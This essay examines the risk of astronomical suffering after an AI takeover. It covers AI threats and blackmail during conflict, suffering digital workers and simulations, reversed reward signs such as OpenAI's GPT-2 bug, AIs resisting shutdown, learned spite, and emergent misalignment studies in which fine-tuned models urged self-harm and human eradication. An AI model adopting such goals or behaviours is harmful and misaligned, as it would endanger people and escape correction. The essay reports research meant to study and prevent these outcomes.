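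The forecasting site Metaculus has hosted questions about AI catastrophes. Hadshar lists its forecasts as a 3.99% chance that an AI failure reduces the human population by more than 10% by 2100, and a 1.9% chance of extinction. Both forecasts concern population size and don't cover quality of life.

Mass suffering is in principle easier to bet on than extinction, because people would still be alive when the market closed. A market could use the same happiness scores as the 2023 study. But an AI that had taken control might not allow honest opinion polls, and money would be of little use to people who were suffering severely. The market could also close long before any suffering began. Such a market might work fairly well for a gradual decline in well-being, but it would give traders little reason to think carefully about the worst outcomes.

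### One number for several kinds of doom

In September 2026, millions of people learned that AI researchers regularly estimate the chance of catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* calls "doom" a catch-all and lists several warnings side by side. They describe different events:

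| Person | Warning | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Paul Christiano | No figure | Humans permanently lose control, and "most people could die" |

Hubinger's figure is the clearest because it covers only outcomes in which everyone dies, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Amodei's wording for his 25% could cover extinction, a permanent dictatorship or mass torment, so the higher number doesn't show that he thinks extinction is more likely than Hubinger does.

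Headlines often omit these differences. Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Loss of control isn't the same as extinction, and in 2023 Christiano estimated only about even odds that most people would die after a takeover.

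Research summaries do the same thing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that AI researchers gave a mean of 14.4% for "extinction risk" within 100 years, but the AI Impacts question behind that figure also covered permanent disempowerment. Next to this figure, it lists individual estimates, including Christiano's 46%, which covers much more than extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that definitions of doom vary, but readers who see only the list will probably take every number as a chance of extinction.

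Surveys about policy show even less about what people fear. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. People could support this because they feared extinction, mass suffering, or losing their jobs.

A single figure for the chance of doom can combine very different outcomes, and it can fall even as the risk of suffering rises. Suppose two people both put the chance of doom at 20%. The first means only extinction. The second gives 5% to extinction, 14% to a future where humans lose power but live tolerable lives, and 1% to one where an AI keeps them in torment. The second person then decides that AIs are more likely to spare people but also more likely to mistreat them, and changes the figures to 2%, 14% and 2%. Their chance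 of doom has fallen to 18%, but their chance of torment has doubled and now equals their chance of extinction.

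## How likely is suffering as a means to some other goal?

No one has published a probability that an AI would cause mass suffering as a means to some other goal. Drescher's estimate of 0.1–10% for s-risks comes closest, because it rests mainly on conflict between AIs. Several researchers think most of the danger comes from this kind of suffering, since an AI would not need an unusual motive to cause suffering it found useful.

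In his 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Max Daniel says he thinks it very unlikely that people will build an AI whose final goal is to create suffering, and that evil intent accounts "only for a tiny part" of the problem. He points out that most wars and factory farming cause great suffering without evil intent. His example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would be indifferent to suffering, so it would cause some whenever that led to more paperclips.

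The same applies to any AI whose goals leave suffering out. Such an AI wouldn't object to causing suffering, but it would still need a reason to create minds that suffer. Researchers have mainly proposed three: using pain to guide workers, gaining information from simulations that contain suffering, and using torture as a threat.

### Workers that learn through pain

An AI that had taken over might create vast numbers of robots or programs to do its work. Daniel suggests that some of them could be sentient and learn from suffering, much as people learn not to touch a hot plate. For that to amount to an s-risk, several things would have to be true:

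- The AI gives its work to many separate minds that keep learning or reacting for themselves.
- Pain, or something like it, guides those minds at least as well as the alternatives.
- The programs involved are conscious, so the signal actually hurts.
- The AI doesn't care enough about suffering to pay for a painless design.

The main evidence that pain is useful comes from animals. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded that people should regard at least all vertebrates as capable of feeling pain. Sotala and Gloor reason that because pain evolved, it may be the simplest way to guide behaviour.

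This is weaker evidence about designed workers than about animals. Evolution works by small changes to existing bodies, and most animals have to learn about many dangers for themselves. An AI could train one worker and copy it a billion times, and every copy would already know to avoid the hot plate. Pain would be most useful to workers that kept meeting unfamiliar dangers. In the online discussion of Daniel's talk, one commenter argued that pain may have evolved as a rough substitute for calculating how bad something is, and that a designed agent could do the calculation directly.

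Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, gives another reason for doubt. A program learns to choose actions that earn a higher total score, and only the differences between scores matter. Suppose every step of an endless task scores between −10 and 0. Adding 11 to each score makes them all positive but leaves the best course of action unchanged. Sotala and Gloor mention a similar idea from the philosopher David Pearce, who argued that "gradients of bliss" could motivate minds that never suffer. We don't know whether changing the scores would spare a worker any pain, because suffering might depend on a score being negative, on a sudden drop, or on something else.

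An AI might have little use for pleasant feelings in its workers, even if such feelings could guide them. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson proposed that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as an urge to escape when afraid, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and relationships over time. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI in strict control of its workers might want the specific responses but not the independence that comes with exploration. Its workers would then have many bad experiences and hardly any good ones, which could meet even the strictest of the paper's three tests for a suffering outcome.

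Bostrom raised a related worry that, among uploaded people who work constantly, the most productive might be anxious or unhappy. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that Hanson's forecast depends on economic pressure happening to favor the workers' well-being.

Whether the workers are conscious matters even more, and depends on how simple a program can be and still suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, many workers might be able to do their jobs without one. The answer would be the same for every worker of the same design, so an AI might have trillions of suffering workers or none, and adding more workers would not make it more likely that they suffer.

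An AI that cared slightly about suffering might still not prevent it. DiGiovanni writes in his 2023 guide that this kind of s-risk is unlikely by default if it is very easy to design minds that suffer little or not at all, but that if it is difficult, some agents may not have a strong enough incentive to make the effort. Preventing suffering could take far more resources than sparing humanity. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would take well under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. A painless design that made every worker 1% less efficient would use up about 1% of those resources, at least ten million times as much, so an AI could care enough to save every human and still use workers that suffer.

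An AI that cares about welfare might still use workers that suffer. Sotala and Gloor describe one that cares only about humans and sufficiently human-like minds, so its concern might not extend to its workers. They also describe one that wants as much happiness as possible but counts each second of delay in settling space as a loss of 10^14 potential lives. If painless workers took longer to develop, that AI might send suffering ones instead.

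### Simulations run for information

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses an AI that simulates humans in enough detail to make them conscious. The AI could put these people in different situations to study psychology and society, then destroy them. Bostrom calls this kind of harm to simulated minds "mind crime".

Detailed knowledge of people would be most useful to an AI while they could still stop it. After a takeover, it would have far more computing power but less need to predict human behavior. Humans might remain interesting as an example of a species that builds AI, but the risk of suffering from studying them probably wouldn't grow in proportion to the AI's resources.

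Questions about aliens could matter for much longer. Daniel suggests that a paperclip maximiser might run sentient simulations to estimate its chance of meeting aliens who could disrupt production. An AI might simulate the evolution of life to locate the "Great Filter", whatever obstacle stops most lifeless planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. If the obstacle comes early, few rivals may exist. Such a simulation could contain generations of animals that starve, fall ill or get eaten.

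DiGiovanni gives two conditions for this route. Detailed simulations would have to produce better forecasts than simpler ones, and represent their subjects so faithfully that the subjects were sentient. The AI would also have to leave the suffering in. It might do so to keep the results accurate, since a world without hunger or predators could evolve differently, or just because removing the suffering would take extra work.

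The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the simulations need so much detail. Engineers predict how air flows over a wing without modelling every molecule, and an AI might estimate how often intelligence evolves without simulating each animal's experience. A superintelligence might also infer most of what it needs from data it already has. Simulations of individual people are harder to simplify, because a model that predicts everything a person would say and do might need many of the processes that make that person conscious.

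Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. A completely faithful simulation of that history would contain only about as much suffering as the original, so an AI would need to run a great many simulations, or much larger ones, to cause an s-risk.

### Threats against those who care about suffering

Daniel uses an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* to illustrate how suffering can be a way to apply pressure. An uploaded woman refuses to run her owner's house, so an operator speeds up time for her, and she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. His only aim is to make her obey.

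A threat can also target someone who cares about the victims. For example, one AI might threaten to torture digital minds unless a rival gives in. If the rival does, nobody has to suffer, except perhaps a few minds the AI hurts to prove it is serious.

Once the rival has refused, torture gains the AI nothing from that rival and uses up resources. The AI would go ahead only if it had already bound itself to do so or wanted others to believe its future threats. Even so, there could be a great deal of torture. In an invented example, a successful threat wins 10% of all resources and carrying out a failed one uses up 1%. The AI then gains on average if more than one in eleven threats succeeds, so it could gain even if nine out of ten failed and it carried out every one of those. A rival that was certain never to give in would remove the incentive, but only if the AI knew this before committing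 itself.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026), a central concern of DiGiovanni's is that AIs may make commitments without full knowledge. Suppose two AIs are dividing a resource, and each can build a successor that must demand 60% of it. If checking what the other has done takes time, both may lock in the demand before finding out that their demands add up to 120%. Neither successor can back down, so they end up in a conflict that both sides wanted to avoid.

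A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. One example is a surrogate goal. An AI that hates suffering could build a successor that cares slightly more about something harmless, such as preventing a meaningless pattern from appearing in computer memory. A rival would then threaten to create the pattern rather than to torture anyone, and if bargaining failed, it would produce many meaningless patterns. Alternatively, two AIs could agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one, though this would prevent suffering only if the simulated soldiers could not suffer.

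DiGiovanni expects AIs to use these methods by default but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely. An AI might refuse because it expects its rival to demand more once conflict becomes less harmful. The two sides might also insist on different versions of a method. Developers could accidentally rule out surrogate goals if they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed every human, nobody could approve the change.

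Sotala and Gloor describe another safety measure that could backfire. They consider giving AIs a simple fallback goal in case developers fail to instil the full set of human values, but warn against making that goal the reduction of suffering. If several superintelligences existed, the others could create suffering to control the one trying to reduce it.

### Does hating suffering attract it?

Christiano had singled out conflict as the only named scenario likely to lead to optimised suffering. In the 2017 discussion he went further, arguing that almost all s-risks occur because some civilisations hate suffering. He presumably meant optimised suffering, since an AI could create suffering workers even if nobody objected. On his view, someone who cares only about suffering should not assume that humanity's descendants would be better than a random civilisation, because their desire to prevent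 suffering would also give others a reason to threaten it.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and AI safety, replied that civilisations that hate suffering might just as plausibly reduce the total amount of it, by stopping it wherever they found it and perhaps by bargaining with others to do the same. Dai thought people knew too little about ethics and decision theory to settle the question, and preferred to keep civilisation going so that a well-designed AI could consider it later. Christiano accepted that even modest uncertainty about one's moral views could justify waiting.

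Neither of them estimated how many threats would fail or how much suffering a concerned civilisation could prevent, and the likelihood of such suffering depends on both. For an AI takeover, Christiano's argument is somewhat reassuring, since threats of torture are useless between AIs that don't care who suffers. If a single indifferent AI held all the power, it could only threaten someone elsewhere, such as an alien civilisation.

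The Center on Long-Term Risk has nevertheless concentrated on conflict for years. In a research agenda he began publishing in December 2019, Jesse Clifton, later the centre's director, wrote that threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. The agenda includes threats by humans with AI help, so it isn't only about takeover. Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda*, describes deliberate suffering during conflict between advanced AIs as the centre's primary concern. She proposes testing current models for warning signs, such as a tendency to make large threats, escalate disputes or punish wrongdoers too harshly. Another sign is tolerance for risk, because an AI that is willing to gamble with its resources should be more willing to fight.

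The Center on Long-Term Risk has since widened its focus. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes its research as mainly about reducing conflict between powerful AIs, but says its experimental work is on malicious personalities in language models. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, from 2026, also considers AIs that want to cause suffering outside any conflict, and says that no specific path to catastrophe "stands out as particularly likely". Conflict remains important to its work, though. *Research*, which lists its publications up to 2026, says Clifton's agenda is still influential and includes plans for further work on safe Pareto improvements in 2027.

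The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote, in a post about systems with multiple AIs, that several kinds of deliberate suffering are among the largest s-risks "in expectation". That judgment reflects how severe the suffering would be as well as how probable it is, so a group can focus on conflict without considering it the most likely cause of suffering.

### How much suffering would be useful?

An AI that uses suffering as a means has no reason to cause more than it needs. It would not make workers suffer after their work was finished, and Bostrom expects it to discard simulations "once their informational usefulness has been exhausted". Simulating people also takes computing power that the AI could use for its actual goal.

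Gathering information usually has diminishing returns. An AI that estimates something by averaging random simulations needs four times as many runs to halve its error. A paperclip maximiser would stop once further accuracy was worth less than the paperclips it could make with the same resources.

Gloor (2016) argues in *Suffering-Focused AI Safety* that an AI with modest goals might keep running simulations for much longer. He imagines a "paperclip protector" that cares only about keeping one paperclip safe. Protecting it takes few resources, so the AI would have "much greater room" for computations that might help in some small way, including simulations of possible dangers. Bostrom adds that a reasonable AI never becomes completely certain that it has achieved its goal, so it always has some reason to keep checking. A paperclip protector that controlled a galaxy might therefore simulate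 possible attackers indefinitely, or it might use those resources for physical defenses such as thicker walls instead.

Even a small share of an AI's resources could produce suffering on an astronomical scale. A reviewer of Clifton's agenda saw few plausible paths to s-risks and thought conflict was the most plausible. Another reader objected that an intergalactic civilisation would cause an s-risk by spending 0.01% of its resources on programs that suffer. If each star supported 10^25 minds, 0.01% of the minds around one star would be 10^21, about ten billion times the number of humans who have ever lived. The reviewer replied that their doubts were about the largest s-risks, in which agents widely optimise for suffering.

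Threats, unlike the other uses of suffering, are meant to be as bad as possible for the target. An AI gains nothing from making its workers suffer more than their tasks require, but a worse threat may win a larger concession. Conflict is therefore the most likely of the three uses to produce optimised suffering, even if workers or simulations are more likely to produce some suffering.

### Would living humans be among the victims?

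Most of the victims would probably be new digital minds. An AI that could design workers for each task would not need human ones, and an alien species or simulated animal population would not have to include anyone from Earth. These uses are therefore weak evidence about what would happen to people alive today.

Simulations of humans are less clear-cut, because the AI might copy the brains of real people or invent typical ones. Invented brains would almost certainly not match those of anyone alive today. Copies of real brains would have the original people's memories, and whether the copies' suffering counts as the suffering of the originals depends on one's view of personal identity.

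Threats pose the greatest risk to living humans, because hostages are valuable when someone powerful cares about those particular people. In one online discussion, a commenter suggested that if developers aligned even one powerful AI, misaligned rivals could torture living humans to blackmail it. The original poster replied that this required a long chain of events. Developers would have to solve alignment, a second AI would have to appear before the first gained complete control, and the second AI would have to prefer this kind of blackmail to other tactics. If the hostages were simulated, it would also have to convince its target that they were conscious. The commenter still thought such blackmail likely in a world with 10 to 100 powerful AIs.

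The danger of blackmail arises mostly during a struggle for control, because a takeover would not be complete if an aligned AI were still strong enough to be worth blackmailing. After a complete takeover, the AI would need someone else to threaten, such as aliens or distant parties that it believes it can bargain with even without communicating.

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that an AI might harm people as part of a threat, though he says it is unclear why anyone would care about harming a group as powerless as humans would be after a takeover. The AI might make the threat itself, or another party might pay it to carry one out. He thinks this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. He gives no separate figure for threats but includes them among the motives to kill or alter people, which he considers unlikely overall.

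### How authors rank the three uses

Few authors directly compare workers, simulations and threats as sources of suffering. Tomasik scores the expected suffering from a typical rogue AI in arbitrary units, while the other entries are probabilities or verbal judgments.

| Author | Workers | Simulations | Threats and conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik | 20 | 80 | No score |
| Christiano | Unlikely to lead to optimised suffering | Unlikely to lead to optimised suffering | Ranked highest |
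| Drescher | No weight published | No weight published | Main basis for a 0.1–10% chance of an s-risk |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | No weight published | No weight published | Among the largest in expectation |
| Greenblatt | No weight published | No weight published | Part of an unlikely category, with no separate figure |
| Daniel | More plausible than evil intent | More plausible than evil intent | More plausible than evil intent |
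| Sotala and Gloor | No weight published | No weight published | No weight published |
| DiGiovanni | No weight published | No weight published | No weight published |

Tomasik considers suffering in simulations four times as likely as suffering among workers, while Christiano considers suffering from conflict more likely than either. They may not disagree much, because Tomasik counts suffering of any intensity, whereas Christiano was interested in suffering that someone had deliberately maximised.

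The most likely use of suffering also depends on how many powerful agents remain. A single indifferent AI that has taken over completely has no rivals to threaten but could still want workers and information, so those uses are more likely than threats. Threats become much more important if several AIs share power and at least one cares about suffering. Estimates that cover both kinds of takeover therefore depend partly on how likely each kind is. Among the authors in the table, only Drescher includes that probability in a published estimate.

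## How likely is an AI that aims at suffering?

An AI could also cause suffering because its final goals include it. The best-known estimate covers only a sign error, in which an AI pursues the exact opposite of the intended goal. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. Less extreme near misses and AIs that learn spite are probably more likely, but nobody seems to have published an estimate for either.

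### Two ways of narrowly missing

In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes two near misses, one of which he calls SignFlip. Developers give an AI a perfect description of human values, V, and tell it to maximise V. A cosmic ray flips one bit in the AI's memory, and it maximises −V instead. It fills every galaxy it can reach with torment, because that is the future people would value least. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would guard against cosmic rays, and having separate teams each write out the goal could catch human errors.

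People make slips of this kind. During the 2016 US presidential election, an aide to John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, asked the IT staff whether an email about his Gmail account was genuine. A colleague typed "legitimate" instead of "illegitimate", and hackers got into the account. The reply was dangerous because it was almost right, whereas gibberish would have done no harm.

Tomasik's other case, MisconfiguredMinds, requires a less precise accident. People ask an AI to fill space with as many happy creatures as possible, but it slightly misunderstands happiness. It creates creatures with slightly abnormal brains, who live with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. This future would contain far less suffering than SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause any. But the AI would have no reason to stop making these minds, whereas an AI that used suffering as a means would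 stop when the suffering was no longer useful.

If nobody tried to give AIs human values, an AI would end up with some unrelated goal, and the risk of a near miss would be roughly zero. The risk would also be zero if alignment worked perfectly, so it must peak somewhere in between. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve, which economists use to argue that tax revenue peaks at some rate between 0% and 100%. More alignment research could therefore increase or reduce the risk, depending on which side of the peak we are on.

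We can't infer from the argument where the risk peaks or how high the peak is. The curve could have the same shape whether it peaked at one in a million or one in ten. The argument is also about the overall risk, which can fall while near misses make up a growing share of the remaining failures. The figures below are invented.

| Quality of alignment | AI with unrelated goals | Near miss | Near misses as a share of failures |
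|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 60% | 1% | 2% |
| Moderate | 20% | 4% | 17% |
| Good | 2% | 1% | 33% |

Moving from moderate to good alignment cuts the chance of a near miss from 4% to 1%, but doubles the chance that a given failure is a near miss. Someone could therefore expect alignment research to make suffering less likely overall but takeovers worse when they happen.

Tomasik doubts that near-miss AIs would cause more total suffering than indifferent ones. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid the worst kinds of agony, while nothing in a paperclip maximiser's goal would stop it from simulating animals being eaten alive if the results were useful. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand sentience and create far fewer sentient minds than a well-aligned AI would. However, SignFlip and scenarios close to it would be so bad that they could account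 for most of the expected suffering even if they were very unlikely. Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion.

### The bug that reversed a reward

A small-scale sign error has already happened at OpenAI. *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an attempt to teach GPT-2, an early language model, to write in a style that people liked.

The method comes from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Human labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and GPT-2 then practised writing continuations that the reward model would score highly. The full reward for a continuation y of a passage x was:

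R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes y, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model writes it. The last term, the KL penalty, lowers the reward when the model drifts from normal writing, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, a model can earn high scores with text that makes no sense.

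While reorganising the code, OpenAI's programmers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The reward included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and reversing that as well would have led the model to produce gibberish. But the bug also reversed the penalty's sign a second time, so the penalty still worked, and the model sought the lowest possible score while still writing fluent English. OpenAI had told the labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished.

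The output that OpenAI called "maximally bad" was bad only by the standard in the labellers' instructions. An AI with a reversed reward produces whatever scores lowest under the original reward. That would be mass torment only if torment scored below an empty universe, and many rewards that developers might use would not cover such futures at all.

Learned rewards also become unreliable on inputs unlike their training data. Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty partly to keep the model within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. A much more capable AI with a reversed reward might leave that range and find strange patterns that score very low but contain no suffering. Reversing the reward would reliably lead to mass suffering only if the AI had an unusually accurate picture of human values.

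### One in 3,000, one in 30,000 or one in a million

In 2020, LessWrong user Anirandis cited OpenAI's story in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* and asked whether people could still consider a worse-than-death outcome from a sign error very unlikely, given that such a bug had occurred.

One commenter put the probability near zero, because everything about the AI would have to be nearly perfect except for a single bit that reversed its goal. They argued that an AI with a poor description of human values would use people as raw material, whether it was trying to promote those values or oppose them. They made an exception for AI modeled on humans, such as uploaded brains that had gone through a harsh selection process. In that case, they thought a worse-than-death outcome might be "near certain", since humans already torture each other.

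Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that developers would notice the problem and turn the AI off, "as OpenAI did in fact do". OpenAI's account is less reassuring, since nobody intervened before training ended. But Shah's argument can hold even if developers react slowly, because a catastrophe would also require the AI to learn how to stop people from turning it off before they did so.

This argument persuaded Kokotajlo to lower his estimate by a factor of about ten. When Shah asked for his original estimate, Kokotajlo said he hadn't had a specific number in mind but would probably have said 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten. His new estimate was therefore about 1 in 30,000, with a range from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300,000. He still worried that an important AI might learn faster than expected, that the people in charge might be grossly negligent, or that bad luck might keep them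 from noticing.

Kokotajlo's figures are unconditional, so they already allow for the chance that developers never make the mistake or that they catch it in time.

Shah put the chance at "under one in a million" that an AI that knows nothing at first and then trains on the opposite of the intended goal "kills us all before we notice something wrong". He assumed that this bug had already happened, and he was estimating the chance of death, not torment. He would have gone lower if he didn't distrust very small probabilities. He said he would also give about one in a million to a mugger who claimed to be God, and still wouldn't pay. He expected similar bugs to happen again but not to have a large effect on the world.

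Shah thought an AI that started out knowing nothing would most likely fail to learn anything if its goal had a sign error, as had happened many times when he made this mistake himself. He accepted that a sign error "seems possible" in an AI that already knew a great deal about the world and was then given a goal in code, which it took literally. But he seriously doubted that anyone would build AI that way.

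GPT-2 was somewhere between these two cases. It had already learned to write from many web pages before its reward training, which is why the reversed reward produced fluent text. Developers still usually train language models in that order, so a modern model would start its reward training with far more knowledge than Shah's blank slate. This weakens his argument, but a reversed reward would still change the model's behaviour step by step, giving people many chances to notice it getting worse.

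Kokotajlo and Shah also disagreed about what to do. Kokotajlo thought prevention would take little effort, since another hour or so of checking the code could have caught OpenAI's bug. Shah thought warning machine-learning researchers about the risk would do more harm than good, even if its probability were 1 in 30,000, because it would mainly convince them that people worried about AI were crazy.

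By September 2020, Anirandis thought developers would probably catch an obvious sign error before releasing an AI, and was more worried about errors after release. The writer Gwern Branwen had given an example in which a programmer changes the meaning of a yes-or-no setting in a database but doesn't update every program that uses it. An AI that is still learning then starts to make its target as bad as possible. Shah's one-in-a-million estimate doesn't cover this case, because the AI would already be capable when the error occurred.

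### The same estimate, given a takeover

Kokotajlo's figure is the chance that an AI fills the universe with torment against its developers' wishes. Such an AI would have taken over, so we can divide the figure by the chance of a takeover to get the chance of this outcome given a takeover. Using Christiano's 22% chance of a takeover, 1 in 30,000 becomes about 1 in 6,600, or 0.015%. The last column compares this with Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction given a takeover.

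| Sign-error catastrophe, unconditional | Given a takeover | Extinction is more likely by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.15% | 165 |
| 1 in 30,000 | 0.015% | 1,650 |
| 1 in 300,000 | 0.0015% | 16,500 |

The table combines guesses from three people, and the results depend on which takeover estimate is used. For someone who thinks a takeover is 80% likely, an overall chance of 1 in 30,000 becomes 0.004% given a takeover. Even the top row is below the 0.25% from applying Christiano's ratio of 1 to 100 to Greenblatt's extinction estimate. We should expect this, because a sign error is only one of several ways an AI could produce optimised suffering.

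### When one in a million is too many

Tomasik uses a short calculation to show why such small probabilities might matter. Suppose the future will contain, on average, a millionth of the suffering that it could. If we call that amount 1 unit, the worst possible future contains a million units. Persuading developers to build an AI that opposes suffering can prevent at most 1 unit, but if the AI's goal gets reversed, it creates a million. If the chance of a reversal is higher than one in a million, the attempt to reduce suffering therefore increases it on average. At Kokotajlo's 1 in 30,000, the expected harm is 33 units, and at the bottom of his range it is more than 3.

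The result depends heavily on the starting assumption, which Tomasik offers only as an example. If the future will contain a thousandth of the possible suffering, efforts to reduce it could prevent up to 1,000 units, and a 1 in 30,000 chance of reversal would be a minor concern.

The calculation also attributes the whole risk of a sign error to people who oppose suffering. Tomasik notes that reversing classical utilitarianism, which also values happiness, would lead to the same worst outcome as reversing a view that counts only suffering, a universe full of torment. If developers were going to give an AI a dislike of pain anyway, encouraging them to do so would add little to the danger. Tomasik has no settled view on whether concern for suffering does more harm than good overall, but he suspects that its effect is quite positive among people who can research such questions further.

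Teaching an AI to care about more species could make a near miss worse. If developers teach an AI to care about insects and the sign of that goal flips, the victims will include astronomical numbers of ants and cockroaches. MisconfiguredMinds lists about 3 billion neurons for a cow and about 85 billion for a human, so an AI might be able to simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Anyone who gives a cow more than a twenty-eighth of a human's moral weight would then consider a future full of miserable cows worse than one full of miserable people.

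Developers might be able to choose goals that are harmless when reversed. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested multiplying the AI's measure of value, U, by X, a trivial feature of the world that the AI can set to 1 or −1. U runs from 0 to 1. An AI that maximises XU sets X to 1 and makes U as high as possible. If the sign flips, the AI minimises XU by setting X to −1 and still makes U as high as possible.

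Yudkowsky proposed giving an AI a surrogate goal, like those meant to defuse threats, so that if its goal were reversed, it would spend its effort producing something meaningless. Anirandis pointed out that this works only if the whole goal is reversed. If an error affected only the part of the AI that deals with suffering, the AI would still avoid producing the meaningless thing. Both proposals also assume that developers can write an AI's goal as a formula, but language models don't get their goals that way.

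### Learning to want harm

An AI could also learn from its training to want other beings to suffer. In 2023, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, defined spite as a motivation to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. It could take the form of a general wish to harm others, a desire for revenge, or hostility towards a particular group. They describe four ways in which training could produce it:

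- **Commitment.** If others believe that an AI will hurt them even at great cost to itself, they are more likely to give in to its demands, so a spiteful AI may do better in training than one that only pretends.
- **Competition.** If developers keep whichever AI gets the highest score, an AI can succeed by lowering its rivals' scores as well as by raising its own.
- **Imitation.** An AI that learns from people who take revenge when it does them no good may learn to do the same.
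- **Faulty generalisation.** An AI may learn to punish others in situations where this makes sense and then do it everywhere.

Human behaviour gives some support to the last two. Macé and colleagues consider an unconditional wish to harm everyone rare in humans, but the desire to punish wrongdoing is widespread. Revenge probably evolved because it deters further attacks, yet people often take revenge in ways that make no sense as a deterrent. Several religions have taught that sinners are punished with eternal torment.

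Training might not correct excessive punishment, because a threat that works is never carried out. Suppose a group of AIs learns to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. No AI betrays the others during training, so the developers never see the punishment and have no chance to discourage it. The first betrayal after training could then trigger it.

Macé and colleagues don't estimate how likely any of this is. They say it is very unclear how a misaligned AI's goals would relate to its training. Motives that an AI picks up early might settle into its final goals, or might disappear as it becomes more capable. If they disappear, training environments that encourage spite are less dangerous than they look, and removing those environments would do less good.

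A spiteful AI might exterminate humanity rather than make people suffer, since most people want to live and killing them would frustrate that preference. The outcome would be worse than death only if the AI wanted its victims to experience the harm, or wanted to keep frustrating their preferences for as long as possible. Only some kinds of spite include either desire. Revenge is probably the most worrying of these, because people so often want wrongdoers to suffer.

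Greenblatt argues that an AI's preference about the people now alive would probably not survive the AI's reflection. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would torment those eight billion people forever. It is a weaker reason to doubt that an AI would keep a general taste for punishment or domination, because such a taste is less specific and could apply to any minds the AI created. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt accepts that goals left over from training could produce "somewhat net negative" universes, though he expects these to be much less bad than ones where an AI optimises for suffering.

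### Malice from narrow training

Experiments since 2025 show that language models can start to express malice without being trained to. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humans.

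Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley's team also ran two comparisons, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Models trained on secure code didn't become malicious, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material. The teaching code was just as flawed, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. They found that each kind of bad advice led to broad misalignment, and that subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than absurd ones. The same thing happened when they rewarded models for wrong answers without showing them any examples. The written reasoning of one of these models sometimes described the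 model as having a "bad boy" persona.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o and found a pattern of internal activity that they called a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models better behaved. They argue that models learn to represent nasty characters from the text they first train on, and that narrow training on bad behaviour makes them act like those characters.

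Several studies support this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a set of persona-related patterns in a model before any fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns during harmful fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without that fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reached rates of up to 62% by strengthening single patterns. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these patterns and found stories about villains and domination. Training models directly on those documents did not reliably make them malicious, but training them on questions and answers based on the same material did.

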